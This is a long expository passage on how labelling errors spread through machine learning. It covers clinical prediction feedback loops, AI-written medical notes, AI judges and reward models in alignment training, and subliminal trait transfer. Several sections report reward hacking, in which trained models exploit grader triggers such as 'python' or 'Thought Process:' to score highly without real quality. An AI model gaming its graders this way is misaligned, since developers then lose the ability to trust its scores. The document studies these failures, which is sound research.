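If the treatment had not worked, the model would have kept its scores of 80% and 40%. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argue that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warn that refitting the model may not be the best response.

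Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a model whose true accuracy never changed. When alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the measured share of correct alerts was off by about 65%.

Developers can't avoid the problem just by using records from before their model's launch, because many hospitals already had simpler warning systems. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital in London to show that ignoring these systems can produce paradoxical test results.

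### How much a model loses when retrained

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this loop with data on 130,000 intensive care patients in Boston and New York. In one simulation, they divided the Boston records into ten periods and trained a model on the first period to predict deaths. In the next period, they changed some of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if treatment had worked, then retrained the model and repeated the process. They always set the threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths.

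When 5% of the correct predictions prevented a death, one retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 44% to 27%. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), one retraining lowered specificity by 9% to 39% in relative terms in the published version of the study, so this example is at the top of the range. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 60% when no correct predictions prevented a death, 48% when 5% did, and 41% when 50% did.

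Oddly, the first 5% did more damage than the next 45 percentage points, possibly because the simulation also included neglect. Vaid and colleagues assumed that staff would pay less attention to patients without an alert, and changed 1% of the correctly cleared survivors to deaths. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients would die, the model correctly predicts 900 of those deaths, and half of the survivors get no alert. Preventing 5% of the 900 predicted deaths removes 45 deaths from the records, and changing 1% of the 4,500 cleared survivors to deaths adds 45. The added deaths are among patients the model scores as low risk, so catching 90% of all deaths requires a lower alert threshold, which causes many more false alarms. Neglect may not be the whole explanation, since Vaid and colleagues say that retraining damages a model even with little or no neglect.

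The researchers also tested whether using one model can distort the labels used to train another. They simulated the use of a kidney injury warning model in New York, then trained a new model to predict deaths, some of which the kidney warnings had prevented. When 5% of correct kidney warnings worked, 18 of the 1,074 deaths in the new training data became survivals, and the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 58%. With so few changed labels, part of that fall could be chance variation between training runs. When 50% worked, 185 deaths became survivals and specificity fell to 54%. A developer who did not know about the kidney model would have no reason to suspect these labels.

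A study of a working system suggests smaller losses. CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. For *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (2025), Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts, reviewed the patients' charts, and used the results to simulate retraining. They judged the scenario in which alerts saved 10% of patients to be the most realistic. Each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time. Vaid and colleagues had found a loss of almost 10% with half as many prevented outcomes, so the size of the effect evidently depends heavily on the data and the assumptions.

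Never retraining a model can also make its predictions worse. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared versions of a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Between 2018 and 2023, the version that was never retrained had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.893 for one retrained every six months. Because this was a simulation, the predictions could not affect who was admitted, so the comparison measures the benefit of retraining but not the harm from the feedback loop.

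### Recording treatment, dropping patients and withholding alerts

Vaid and colleagues tried to address the problem by recording whether clinicians acted on each alert and giving the model that information, but the retrained models relied on it too heavily and did worse on later patients. Ansari and colleagues explain that doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a model can learn to associate treatment with high risk, which makes its predictions even less like the recorded outcomes.

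Another option is to leave the affected patients out of the new training data. In the retraining simulation by Vaid and colleagues, the two remedies mostly restored average precision but not specificity. When the kidney warnings prevented many deaths, neither remedy noticeably helped the new mortality model. Dropping patients also requires good records, because without them a hospital would have to drop everyone the model had flagged, which could be many people. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes a test in which the Epic Sepsis Model, used at hundreds of US hospitals, sent alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients.

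Colacci and colleagues dropped only the flagged patients who did not deteriorate, and concluded that this may help. In the example with 1,000 alerts, this would leave 200 flagged patients, all of whom deteriorated. Pooling them with 1,000 similar patients from before the alerts, 400 of whom deteriorated, would give a risk of 50% instead of the true 40%. The model would still rank high-risk patients at the top but would overstate their risk, and the AUC would not show this error.

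Withholding some alerts at random gives a more direct answer. If the hospital withheld 100 of the 1,000 alerts, about 40 of those patients would deteriorate, which would show that the risk was still 40%, give or take about five points. But alerts would have protected about 20 of those 40 patients. Ansari and colleagues note that withholding alerts becomes harder to justify as a system becomes part of standard care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) discusses trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or units to use a model or not. These trials can measure whether a model helps patients, but they are expensive and may take so long that the model is out of date by the end.

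Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases treatment prevented and adding them back. If other evidence shows that treatment prevented 200 deteriorations, the share of correct alerts is (200 + 200)/1,000, or 40%, and sensitivity is 400/500, or 80%. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. But the method needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and ordinary records may not provide one if something unrecorded affects both who gets treated and who gets worse.

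The model can also use this kind of evidence. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under each treatment option, such as a 40% risk without extra care and 20% with it. Successful treatment would then no longer look like low risk when the model is retrained.

### When an accepted suggestion becomes the label

Clinicians can also turn a model's mistakes into labels by accepting them. Suppose a model suggests a diagnosis for each patient, and clinicians accept a share g of the suggestions without further thought and use their own judgement for the rest. If the model is wrong in a share m of cases and clinicians in a share h, the error rate of the new labels is

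gm + (1 − g)h.

With a model error rate of 20%, a clinician error rate of 10% and an acceptance rate of 60%, 16% of the labels are wrong. If the model's error rate were 5%, only 7% would be wrong, which is below the clinicians' own 10%, so a good model can improve the labels.

The formula assumes that clinicians accept right and wrong suggestions equally often. But the next model's errors depend mainly on how often they accept wrong suggestions for each kind of patient, because a classifier with enough data predicts the label most often given to similar cases. Suppose a classifier labels enlarged hearts as normal in intensive care patients. If clinicians accept 40% of these suggestions and correct the rest, most of the new labels are right and the next classifier can learn to avoid the mistake. If they accept 60%, the next classifier repeats the mistake for all such patients.

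Surveys of how often clinicians agree with alerts can't establish this figure. *From Algorithm to Bedside* warns of *automation bias*, in which clinicians defer to a program even when their own judgement would have been right. In the Toronto survey, clinicians disagreed with 34 of the 100 alerts, so they did not accept every alert. But the survey can't show how many of the other 66 were wrong, because a patient who stayed well may have done so because of the alert.

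When clinicians accept most of a model's outputs, the error rate of the labels can rise far above the clinicians' own over several rounds of retraining. Suppose clinicians are wrong 10% of the time, and each new model repeats the errors in its training labels and adds another five percentage points. If clinicians accept a fraction g of the model's outputs and label the remaining cases themselves, the labels' error rate settles at 10 + 5g/(1 − g) per cent.

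| Suggestions accepted | Wrong labels in the long run |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 15% |
| 80% | 30% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 100% | No limit below 100% |

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated repeated updates to a model that predicted deaths, using data from 31,269 intensive care stays. In the simulation, when the model wrongly predicted a death, clinicians who trusted it switched the patient to palliative care, the patient died, and the death became a label that matched the prediction. When clinicians trusted the model fully, the false-positive rate rose with each update. It rose more slowly when they trusted the model less. In one test, the AUC stayed level, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

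Full trust is an extreme assumption. About 10% of the patients died in the original data, and the model began by wrongly flagging 20% of the survivors. If all the flagged patients died too, mortality would jump to 28% in the first round, which any hospital would notice. The simulation is more believable if the label is a diagnosis that a clinician enters in the record, because a rise in diagnoses is much easier to miss.

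The researchers also tried removing suspect labels. Dropping every new patient the model had predicted would die worked best, and was almost as good as removing only the incorrect labels. Dropping only the lowest-confidence predictions did worse than dropping positive labels at random, so the model's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes, as in self-training.

The later paper *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) suggests that it helps if people catch errors at random. A network that wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, half of whom were then mislabeled, deteriorated less than one that wrongly flagged 10%, all of whom were mislabeled. Both started with about the same number of wrong labels, but random corrections leave some correct labels among every kind of patient, while a stricter threshold removes only the borderline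 errors and leaves the most confident ones.

A wrong prediction can cause the outcome it predicts, and then checking the records cannot reveal the error. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO to patients whose chance of survival, as predicted by a model, is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they do not receive ECMO, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. Even if ECMO improves enough to save many of them, the hospital's data will never show it because they are not offered the treatment.

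Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. Adam and colleagues take their example of a loop in real use from the housing market, where a 2020 analysis found that price estimates on the property website Zillow amplified errors in house prices.

### AI-written notes in the patient record

Language models now write part of the medical record. AI scribes draft notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and other tools summarise the record or write discharge instructions. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) describes such tools as widely available and in many cases already in use at scale. It cites a 2025 report by Tierney and colleagues on more than 2.5 million uses of AI scribes over one year. That count does not show how many hospitals have adopted the tools, or what share of their notes began as AI drafts.

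In a study released in November 2026, Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a language model reads a record that already contains AI-written text. They took 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public collection that predates these tools, and had models write the part of the discharge summary that describes the patient's stay.

One experiment added AI-written summaries of earlier notes to the record until they made up between 5% and 50% of it. Discharge summaries written from that record were slightly worse than when the same amount of text was copied from human notes. At 50%, an AI judge's rating for accuracy was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale. Having a model reword the copied notes had almost no effect, so the harm came from the content of the AI summaries, not their style. The discharge summaries became longer and included more statements that the doctor's version did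 not. The share of statements that contradicted the doctor's version barely changed, so much of the extra material may have been unnecessary rather than false.

The other experiment more closely resembles the spread of a wrong label. A model reworded one passage in each record and added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record, phrased as a possibility. The researchers compared discharge summaries written from the record with and without this addition. The main model repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. For five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. When the models repeated the diagnosis, they almost always still presented it as a possibility, and standard quality scores hardly changed.

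The two models with the highest accuracy ratings repeated the most errors from the records. Their instructions help explain this, because the models were instructed to report a possible finding as possible. A model that accurately summarizes a faulty record will repeat its errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

The models dropped most of the added diagnoses, but the original passage stays in the record, where later models can read it. If five later summaries each had an independent 24.6% chance of repeating it, the chance that at least one did so would be 76%. Summaries of the same record are not independent, so the true figure could be lower, but every repetition adds another copy that later models can read.

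A language model had labeled which summaries repeated the diagnosis, so a clinician on the team checked 24 pairs without knowing its labels. The clinician and the model agreed on 22. The model had labeled 12 pairs as repetitions, and the clinician counted ten of those and no others. If one in six of the model's positive labels were wrong overall, the repetition rate would fall from 24.6% to about 20%.

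The clinician also judged that only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses were truly unsupported, and found most of the others reasonable for the patient. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and five of those seven seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of pairs with and without a repetition, so seven of 14 does not estimate how often unsupported diagnoses reach summaries in practice.

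Liu and colleagues inserted the errors on purpose, so the study does not show how often AI scribes make them. About 95% of the additions used the official name of the diagnosis word for word, which doctors rarely do. They ran only one round and trained no new model on the results, so the study shows that errors pass from one document to the next but not whether they accumulate. They also used only models they could run locally, not the strongest ones available.

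In *Clinical Model Autophagy*, Shih (2026) warns that training on AI-written records could cause model collapse in medicine, but acknowledges that nobody has yet observed this at scale. Shih proposes that hospitals automatically mark every AI-assisted entry and keep a separate archive of notes written without AI. Shih points out that a mark would not show whether an entry is correct. The archive would also shrink as a share of the data as more doctors used AI drafts.

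An unsupported diagnosis can do more harm once it becomes a training label. An AI scribe might add the diagnosis to a record as "possible", and every later summary might keep that word. But a labeller that counted "possible" as diseased, as GPT-4o did for Zhang and colleagues, would still turn it into a definite positive label.

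## AI feedback as training labels in alignment

Some training labels are factual claims, such as a patient's diagnosis. Developers of language models also need labels for how a model should behave, such as which of two answers is more helpful or less dangerous. They use these labels in *alignment training*, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. This training typically requires tens of thousands of human judgements, so developers often have another model judge the answers instead, a method called AI feedback.

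### From comparisons to a trained model

A typical procedure has four steps:

1. The model in training writes two answers to the same question.
2. The judge reads both answers and a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer, and picks one.
3. A *reward model* learns from many such choices to give any single answer a score.
4. A training program uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

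The reward model is usually trained with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an answer with score s₁ is chosen over one with score s₂ is 1/(1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)). If the judge picks one answer over another in 80% of comparisons, that answer ends up 1.39 points ahead. Flipping 10% of the choices at random lowers its share to 74% and its lead to 1.05 points, so random errors shrink the lead but keep the order. A judge that favours long answers does more damage, because the reward model learns to give higher scores for length.

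Some methods do not use a reward model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the model directly on the comparisons, making it more likely to produce the chosen answers and less likely to produce the rejected ones.

The best-known early version comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) drew up a list of roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution. They had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then trained a model on the rewritten ones. That model then went through the four steps above, using AI judgements of harm and human judgements of helpfulness.

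Bai and colleagues also tested AI judges on 438 comparisons with known answers. Large language models that wrote out their reasoning were nearly as accurate as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. In conversations rated by crowdworkers, the model trained with AI feedback was less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback.

That result does not show that the AI labels were more accurate. The human labels came from an earlier project whose workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. For the new test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions, which human labellers could have followed too.

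### How developers use AI feedback now

Anthropic still trains its Claude models this way, but with a much longer constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses, that can train future versions of Claude. Errors could accumulate in such a loop, though people still take part in it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, the training material includes data generated by other models, and paid workers help to improve Anthropic's models by choosing between answers.

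Many developers now replace general principles with a *rubric*, a list of points to check for one question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had a model write 7 to 20 weighted items per question. For a question about stones in the ureter, one essential item is naming a CT scan without contrast dye as the most sensitive test. Common mistakes carry negative weights.

*Rubricon* (2026) used machine-written rubrics to train a nine-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health questions from HealthBench, then tested it on 500 others using rubrics written by experts. The same AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, used the rubrics to score answers in both training and testing, so the test could reward mistakes the trained model had learned from Gemini's scoring.

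Developers also train AI labellers on the scores of other AI labellers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score each answer. The median scores are used to train a smaller reward model, whose scores are then used to train another model. Taking the median removes a mistake made by only one model, but not one that most of the models share. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges provide only about as much information as two independent judges would. Averaging the scores of nine independent judges would cut the typical random error to a third of a single judge's, but averaging two would cut it only to 71%.

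### What judges get wrong

AI judges show three recurring biases in tests. They favour answers in certain positions, longer answers, and answers that they or a related model wrote. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists typical sizes of 5% to 15% for position, 10% to 20% for length and 10% to 25% for self-preference. These ranges are compiled from earlier work, so they are only a rough guide.

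Newer measurements show that the biases vary between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges and found that most favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all five chose it in at least 88% of cases. A preference for length is therefore partly justified, so the unjustified part is harder to remove. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found all three biases in judges that read images as well as text, and length affected these judges more than order did.

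Self-preference is the hardest bias to measure. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may rate its own text higher because the text is better. Separating bias from real differences in quality requires an independent measure of quality. *Judging the Judges* found no consistent tendency for judges to favour their own family of models.

Position bias is the easiest to neutralise. Shuffling the order of the answers turns it into random noise, because it then favours good and bad answers equally often. Shuffling does not reduce length bias or self-preference, because an answer's length and author are the same wherever it appears.

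Judges can also fail badly on unusual input. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which researchers submitted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase instead of an answer. Llama-3-70B accepted these as correct 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 15% of the time. Such answers are rare in ordinary use, so they would barely affect a test of average accuracy, but training can make them common.

### Why training seeks out errors

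A classifier for X-rays learns from labels that are fixed before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers that an AI judge labels, and training favours the answers that score highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so training favours both good and overrated answers.

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 random values from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 16 answers scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Because quality and error vary equally, each contributes on average half of that score, and the answer's true quality is only about 1.25. Choosing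 by true quality would give an average of 1.77.

This kind of error is disappointing but not dangerous, because quality still rises with the number of answers. Rare, large errors are dangerous. Suppose 1 in 1,000 answers also contains a phrase that adds 10 points to the score without improving quality. The table gives the average score and true quality of the top-scoring answer.

| Answers to choose from | Score, ordinary errors | Quality, ordinary errors | Score, with the phrase | Quality, with the phrase |
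| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.6 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |

With 16 answers, the phrase hardly matters. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer contains it, and that answer nearly always scores highest. The average score doubles between 100 and 1,000 answers, while the average quality falls by 40%. A developer who saw only the scores would think the model was improving.

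### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in real reward models. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used a small model's scores to select answers or to train the model that wrote them, and scored the resulting answers with the large model.

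The large model's score first rose and then fell. When the best of n answers was selected, the gain followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selected answers are from typical ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues derived the formula from choices among up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results.

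The labels in this experiment contained no errors, because the experiment defined the large model's choices as correct. The small models still made errors because they learned from a limited number of examples, and selection favored outputs that they wrongly scored highly. Perfect labels would therefore not remove the problem, and neither does dropping the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn directly from comparisons.

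Adding more labels improves the result, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it would raise the gain by only about 41%. Developers should also stop optimizing earlier when they have fewer comparisons. Both studies measure the gap between two models, and the gap between a reward model and people's judgments could behave differently.

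### Reinforcement learning with faulty graders

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a grader that marks each answer right or wrong. A common method, used by Ye and colleagues with MedCalc-Bench, reinforces answers that score above the average for the same question. Gupta and Joshi show that random grading errors multiply the useful signal by 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate). This is the factor 1 − a − b from the formula for noisy yes-or-no labels, and it explains why random errors mostly slow learning down.

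Models can learn despite many such errors. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the review describes, a program reversed the grades on 40% of the questions, and a model's accuracy on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the grades were correct. But a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% of the grades were reversed.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in programming. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 374 problems and tested it on 90 others. When a program reversed all the results in 20% of the groups of answers, the final score stayed within about one percentage point of the score from training with correct results, although given the uncertainty the loss could be nearly three points. Each reversed group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction,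 but the four correct groups for every reversed one outweigh it. Reversing results for individual answers did more harm, lowering the score by about four points at an error rate of only 10%.

The program drew new errors each time a question came up, so no mistake lasted long enough for the model to learn it. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that this does not represent a grader with permanent blind spots. They also tried real AI graders, which read the code and predicted whether it would pass its tests. The untrained model scored 0.487, and training with correct results raised its best score to 0.900. Training with a 30-billion-parameter grader raised it to 0.871, but a 4-billion-parameter grader raised it only to 0.704, about half the improvement from correct results. They did only one training run with each grader.

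Grading errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more harmful than those it cannot exploit. Egashira and colleagues built an arithmetic grader that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. When the trigger was "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64%. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the model used it before training. A permanent error that no answer can exploit, such as the impossible label of −2.75 in MedCalc-Bench, does less harm.

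Similar failures occur with graders that nobody has sabotaged. A model trained with an AI judge that could be fooled by stock openings ended up producing just the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. With another judge, five of ten training runs on a mathematics task collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

In a medical example from the review, a weak judge awarded points using a rubric during training, and a panel of stronger models checked them. Of the points the model newly gained, the share awarded wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. This share did not rise with a strong judge. But judges working without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of the questions, apparently because the rubric left out things that matter in an answer, which a more accurate judge cannot fix.

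Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the test was in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, it correctly completed the text of 55% of them, while a Llama model completed 4%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a higher score on an old test is weak evidence that the labels were good.

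### Whether a student can outdo a poor supervisor

If models become more capable than the people or programs that judge them, every label will come from a weaker supervisor. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI began to study this with *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small model plays the supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure. Researchers train a small model on correct labels, use it to label new examples, and train a large model on those. They also train a copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The main measure is the share of the gap that the large model closes:

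performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, or 60%. Burns and colleagues found that a GPT-4-level student recovered a substantial part of the gap when supervised by a much weaker GPT-2-level model.

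The student did better than its supervisor, which is surprising because it was trained only to match the supervisor's labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains that the labels draw out knowledge the large student model already has. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes related theories in which the student cannot reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, and the gain is larger when the two disagree more. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that the student may not need to be a stronger model. In its simplest case, the student and supervisor have the same design, but the student sees too few labelled examples to copy the supervisor exactly.

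These explanations depend on the supervisor's mistakes being harder to learn than the task. When the mistakes are simple and consistent, like those of the labeller that missed enlarged hearts in intensive care, the student can easily learn them. Burns and colleagues improved their results by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, but this also reinforces the answers that are wrong.

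Later results are mixed. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that when the new examples differed from the supervisor's training data, the student often did worse than the supervisor. Their method combines several weak supervisors and learns which to rely on. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a small network to predict which of the supervisor's labels are correct and discards the rest. Each student then supervises the next, and the gains accumulate, which is the opposite of model collapse. However, developers need correct labels to train the small network.

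### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A labeller can also pass on a trait that does not appear in its labels. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* in 2025. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. A program discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than before the training.

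Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same internal numbers as the teacher. A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose the teacher differs from the shared starting point by a small change δ. On any text, its outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each internal number. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

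δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²,

which is a squared length and so cannot be negative. Whatever the text is about, copying the teacher's outputs moves the student in the teacher's direction or, at worst, not at all. If the two models start from different numbers, J differs between them and the guarantee disappears. The theorem covers small steps and does not say how strongly a trait will show up.

The size of the effect varies widely with the training method and the test instructions. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 10,000 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, 8.9% of the students' replies mentioned wolves. Afterwards, the share reached 50% when the test used the same background instructions as the training, but only 13% to 20% when the instructions differed. The students were trained with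 LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it vanished when the researchers trained the whole model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree on the last point, because they found transfer in a small model without LoRA. To test whether transfer requires a shared starting point, they also compared students with a control group trained on ordinary number lists. The table covers one family of small models and counts a student as a success if it named the animal with a higher probability than every control did.

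| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median rise among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting numbers, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting numbers, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared start, but it is then usually tiny. That fits *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which found no transfer in either direction between the Qwen and OLMo model families in a test of three animals.

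The number lists are more closely related to the trait than they look. Tang and colleagues drew new random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number, and the new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in this family of models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer depends mostly on the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. A filter that looks for suspicious meaning would not detect these differences.

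A trait passed from model to model seems to fade over several generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained chains of models on one another's output and found that a trait that reached the first student weakened slowly but was still present at the end of the chain.

A judge model can also pass a trait to a student model, even when the student writes all the text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a student wrote five number lists for each request, and a judge that preferred cats, lions or pandas chose between them. Training on these choices raised the student's preference for the judge's animal, and training on the reversed choices lowered it. In some cases a second round strengthened the effect. But the researchers determined the judge's choices by comparing its probabilities with a neutral judge's, which isolates the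 trait far better than an ordinary verdict would.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) dropped the neutral judge and used the judge's full score in a standard training method. They detected the trait in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%, which rarely changed the student's answers. They detected no transfer from judges of another model family. Judges that scored rude or harsh answers higher did change the students' answers in some settings. Kim and Choi took the scores from the judge's internal probabilities, so a judge that only writes "A" or "B" may pass on less of the trait.

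Screening training data for harmful content offers limited protection. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in October 2026 that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

### How far the comparison with medicine holds

Systematic labelling errors have the same effect in alignment as in medicine. An AI judge that overrates long answers and a program that misreads "subcutaneous emphysema" both pass a consistent mistake to the next model trained on their labels. A model also has an unfair advantage when it is tested against the source of its training labels, whether it is a chatbot graded by the judge that trained it or a classifier scored against its own labeller's output. In both fields, a model can outperform its labeller if the labeller's errors are random or if the model has information the labeller lacks.

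Subliminal learning probably matters little for most medical labels. The image networks trained on GPT-4o's labels differ from GPT-4o in both their initial weights and their architecture. The risk is more realistic when a hospital trains a small language model on text or scores from a larger model of the same family.

A chatbot trained on an AI judge's scores can learn to write the kinds of answers the judge overrates, so judging errors that were rare before training can become common. An X-ray classifier cannot change the X-rays it is trained on, so rare labelling errors stay rare. A low error rate measured before training is therefore much less reassuring for a judge than for a program that labels scans. The problem comes from the training method rather than the subject, so it also affects medical chatbots trained against a rubric.

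The most important difference from medicine and science is that labels in those fields can be checked against outside evidence. A biopsy can reveal a cancer that both the radiologist and the labeller missed, and a laboratory test can show that an enzyme lacks the function listed in its database entry. No measurement can determine whether a chatbot should have refused a borderline request, or how bluntly it should describe a poor prognosis. Developers can ask more people, but better evidence would not end the disagreement over such questions, and a majority opinion does not establish which answer is right.

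Alignment and medicine both have some labels that can be checked against facts and others that rest on judgement. Developers can test whether a program runs and check a chatbot's factual claims against records, but no outcome shows whether a discharge summary stressed the right things. A hospital that trains a chatbot with AI feedback can check the drug doses the chatbot recommends against a formulary, but it can compare the chatbot's judgement about what to tell a frightened patient only with the judgement of people.

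## Finding wrong labels by audit

An audit checks a sample of the labels against a better source, usually an expert, to estimate how many of the rest are wrong. Experts rarely have time to check more than a few hundred labels, so even an audit that finds no errors can't rule out a small share of wrong labels among the rest.

If a share e of all labels is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen labels are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. For n = 300, that chance is 5% when e is about 1%. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen labels can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels checked.

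The result is much weaker for small groups. If intensive care patients make up 5% of the data, only about 15 of the 300 labels are theirs. Even with no errors among those 15, the group's error rate could be as high as 18%. To lower that limit to 1%, an auditor would need 300 labels from intensive care, which would mean checking about 6,000 labels sampled at random.

A labeller can also have a low error rate while missing every case of a rare condition. Suppose 0.5% of patients have the condition and the labeller marks every patient as negative. Only 0.5% of its labels for that condition are wrong, so it meets a 1% limit. An audit of 300 random labels would have a 22% chance of including none of the missed cases.

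Reviewers make mistakes too. If 1% of the labels are wrong and a reviewer misjudges 3% of cases, the reviewer will reject about 3.9% of the labels, and three-quarters of those will be correct. Auditors who want to measure very low error rates therefore need more than one reviewer for each label.

### Random samples and subgroups

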